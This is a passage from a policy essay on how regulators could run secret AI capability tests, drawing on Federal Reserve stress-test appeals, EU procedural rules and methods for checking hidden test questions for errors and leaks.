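The evaluators still had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. Some of the software that ran the model was proprietary, so they couldn't inspect it. Google also supplied the cloud computer and the service that verified the enclave's fingerprint. Trask and colleagues disclose both weaknesses and report that legal agreements and code review, not computing power, were the main obstacles. The pilot shows that the method can work for a small model, but the largest models need many linked machines.

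A regulator also has to limit who on its own side can see the test. It could show question writers only their own part and let only a few people see all of it, but then fewer people could notice a mistake.

### How a developer could contest a result

Banks have been able to contest their stress test results since 2020. A bank sends the Fed a detailed explanation, and the Fed assesses the request itself, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). Eight banks tried and failed before Goldman Sachs succeeded in 2024, Banking Dive reported. The Fed refused Goldman an informal hearing because it saw no disputed issue that needed further discussion, according to American Banker. After its success, Goldman Sachs (2024) said it would keep pressing for a more transparent process.

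Morgan Stanley won a larger reduction in September 2025, when the Fed cut the bank's buffer from 5.1% to 4.3%. According to Banking Dive, the Fed decided that its loss estimate for some of the bank's loans was too conservative, partly because the portfolio was unusual.

Both banks won by pointing to facts about their own business. Goldman, for instance, argued that losses from selling its GreenSky lending business shouldn't count towards its projected expenses. An AI developer that fails a hidden test is in a weaker position. It may suspect that the grader misread an answer or that a question gave away the solution, but it can't show this without seeing the question.

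The new European rules offer a partial precedent for letting developers contest an assessment. A developer can object that an appointed expert isn't independent, and it gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can show unredacted documents to a few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass them on to the developer. A similar arrangement would let a developer's experts examine disputed test questions. The regulator could then retire those questions and retest the model on new ones. But the European right of access doesn't extend to the Commission's internal documents, so the experts might not see the questions.

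Appeals could also create the one-way ratchet that Barr expected from public comments on the Fed's models, because developers will contest high capability scores and accept low ones. A regulator could balance this by letting the independent evaluator contest low scores through the same procedure.

### How to check a secret test for errors

The Fed has caught at least one serious mistake in its own secret calculations. In 2020 it found that it had used the wrong loss rates for certain public welfare investments, which overstated the projected losses of five banks (Federal Reserve, 2020). It corrected the results and revised two banks' capital requirements. Internal checks can work, then, but outsiders can't tell how many errors they missed.

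A regulator can make outside checks possible without publishing the questions. *GUIGuard-Bench* ties each private evaluation to fixed versions of the data, the instructions, the software and the model that grades the answers. It also publishes its grading programs and a separate public set of tasks. A reviewer with permission to see the private set could repeat the test exactly, so any change in the result must have come from something other than the test, although a repeatable test can still contain bad questions.

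Reviewers have to read the hidden questions to find faulty ones, but they don't have to read them all. Suppose 20 of 400 questions are faulty. A reviewer who examines 60 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty question, provided they can recognise a fault. Skilled people could also attempt the practical tasks with the same tools as the model. If none of them can finish a task, it may be broken, like the Intercode task that required a file the models couldn't reach.

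To check separately for leaks, test writers can plant distinctive strings of text among the questions or answers and later look for them in a model's output. *Benchmark Contamination* cautions that such methods can reveal a leak but can't prove that there wasn't one. Once the regulator has retired a set of questions, it could publish those that are safe to release, along with each model's answers. Outsiders could then find errors in past results and look for the same errors in the current test.

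All of this depends on the regulator disclosing at least its method, which the American government hasn't done for its voluntary testing framework. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check even the parts of the framework that contain no test questions.
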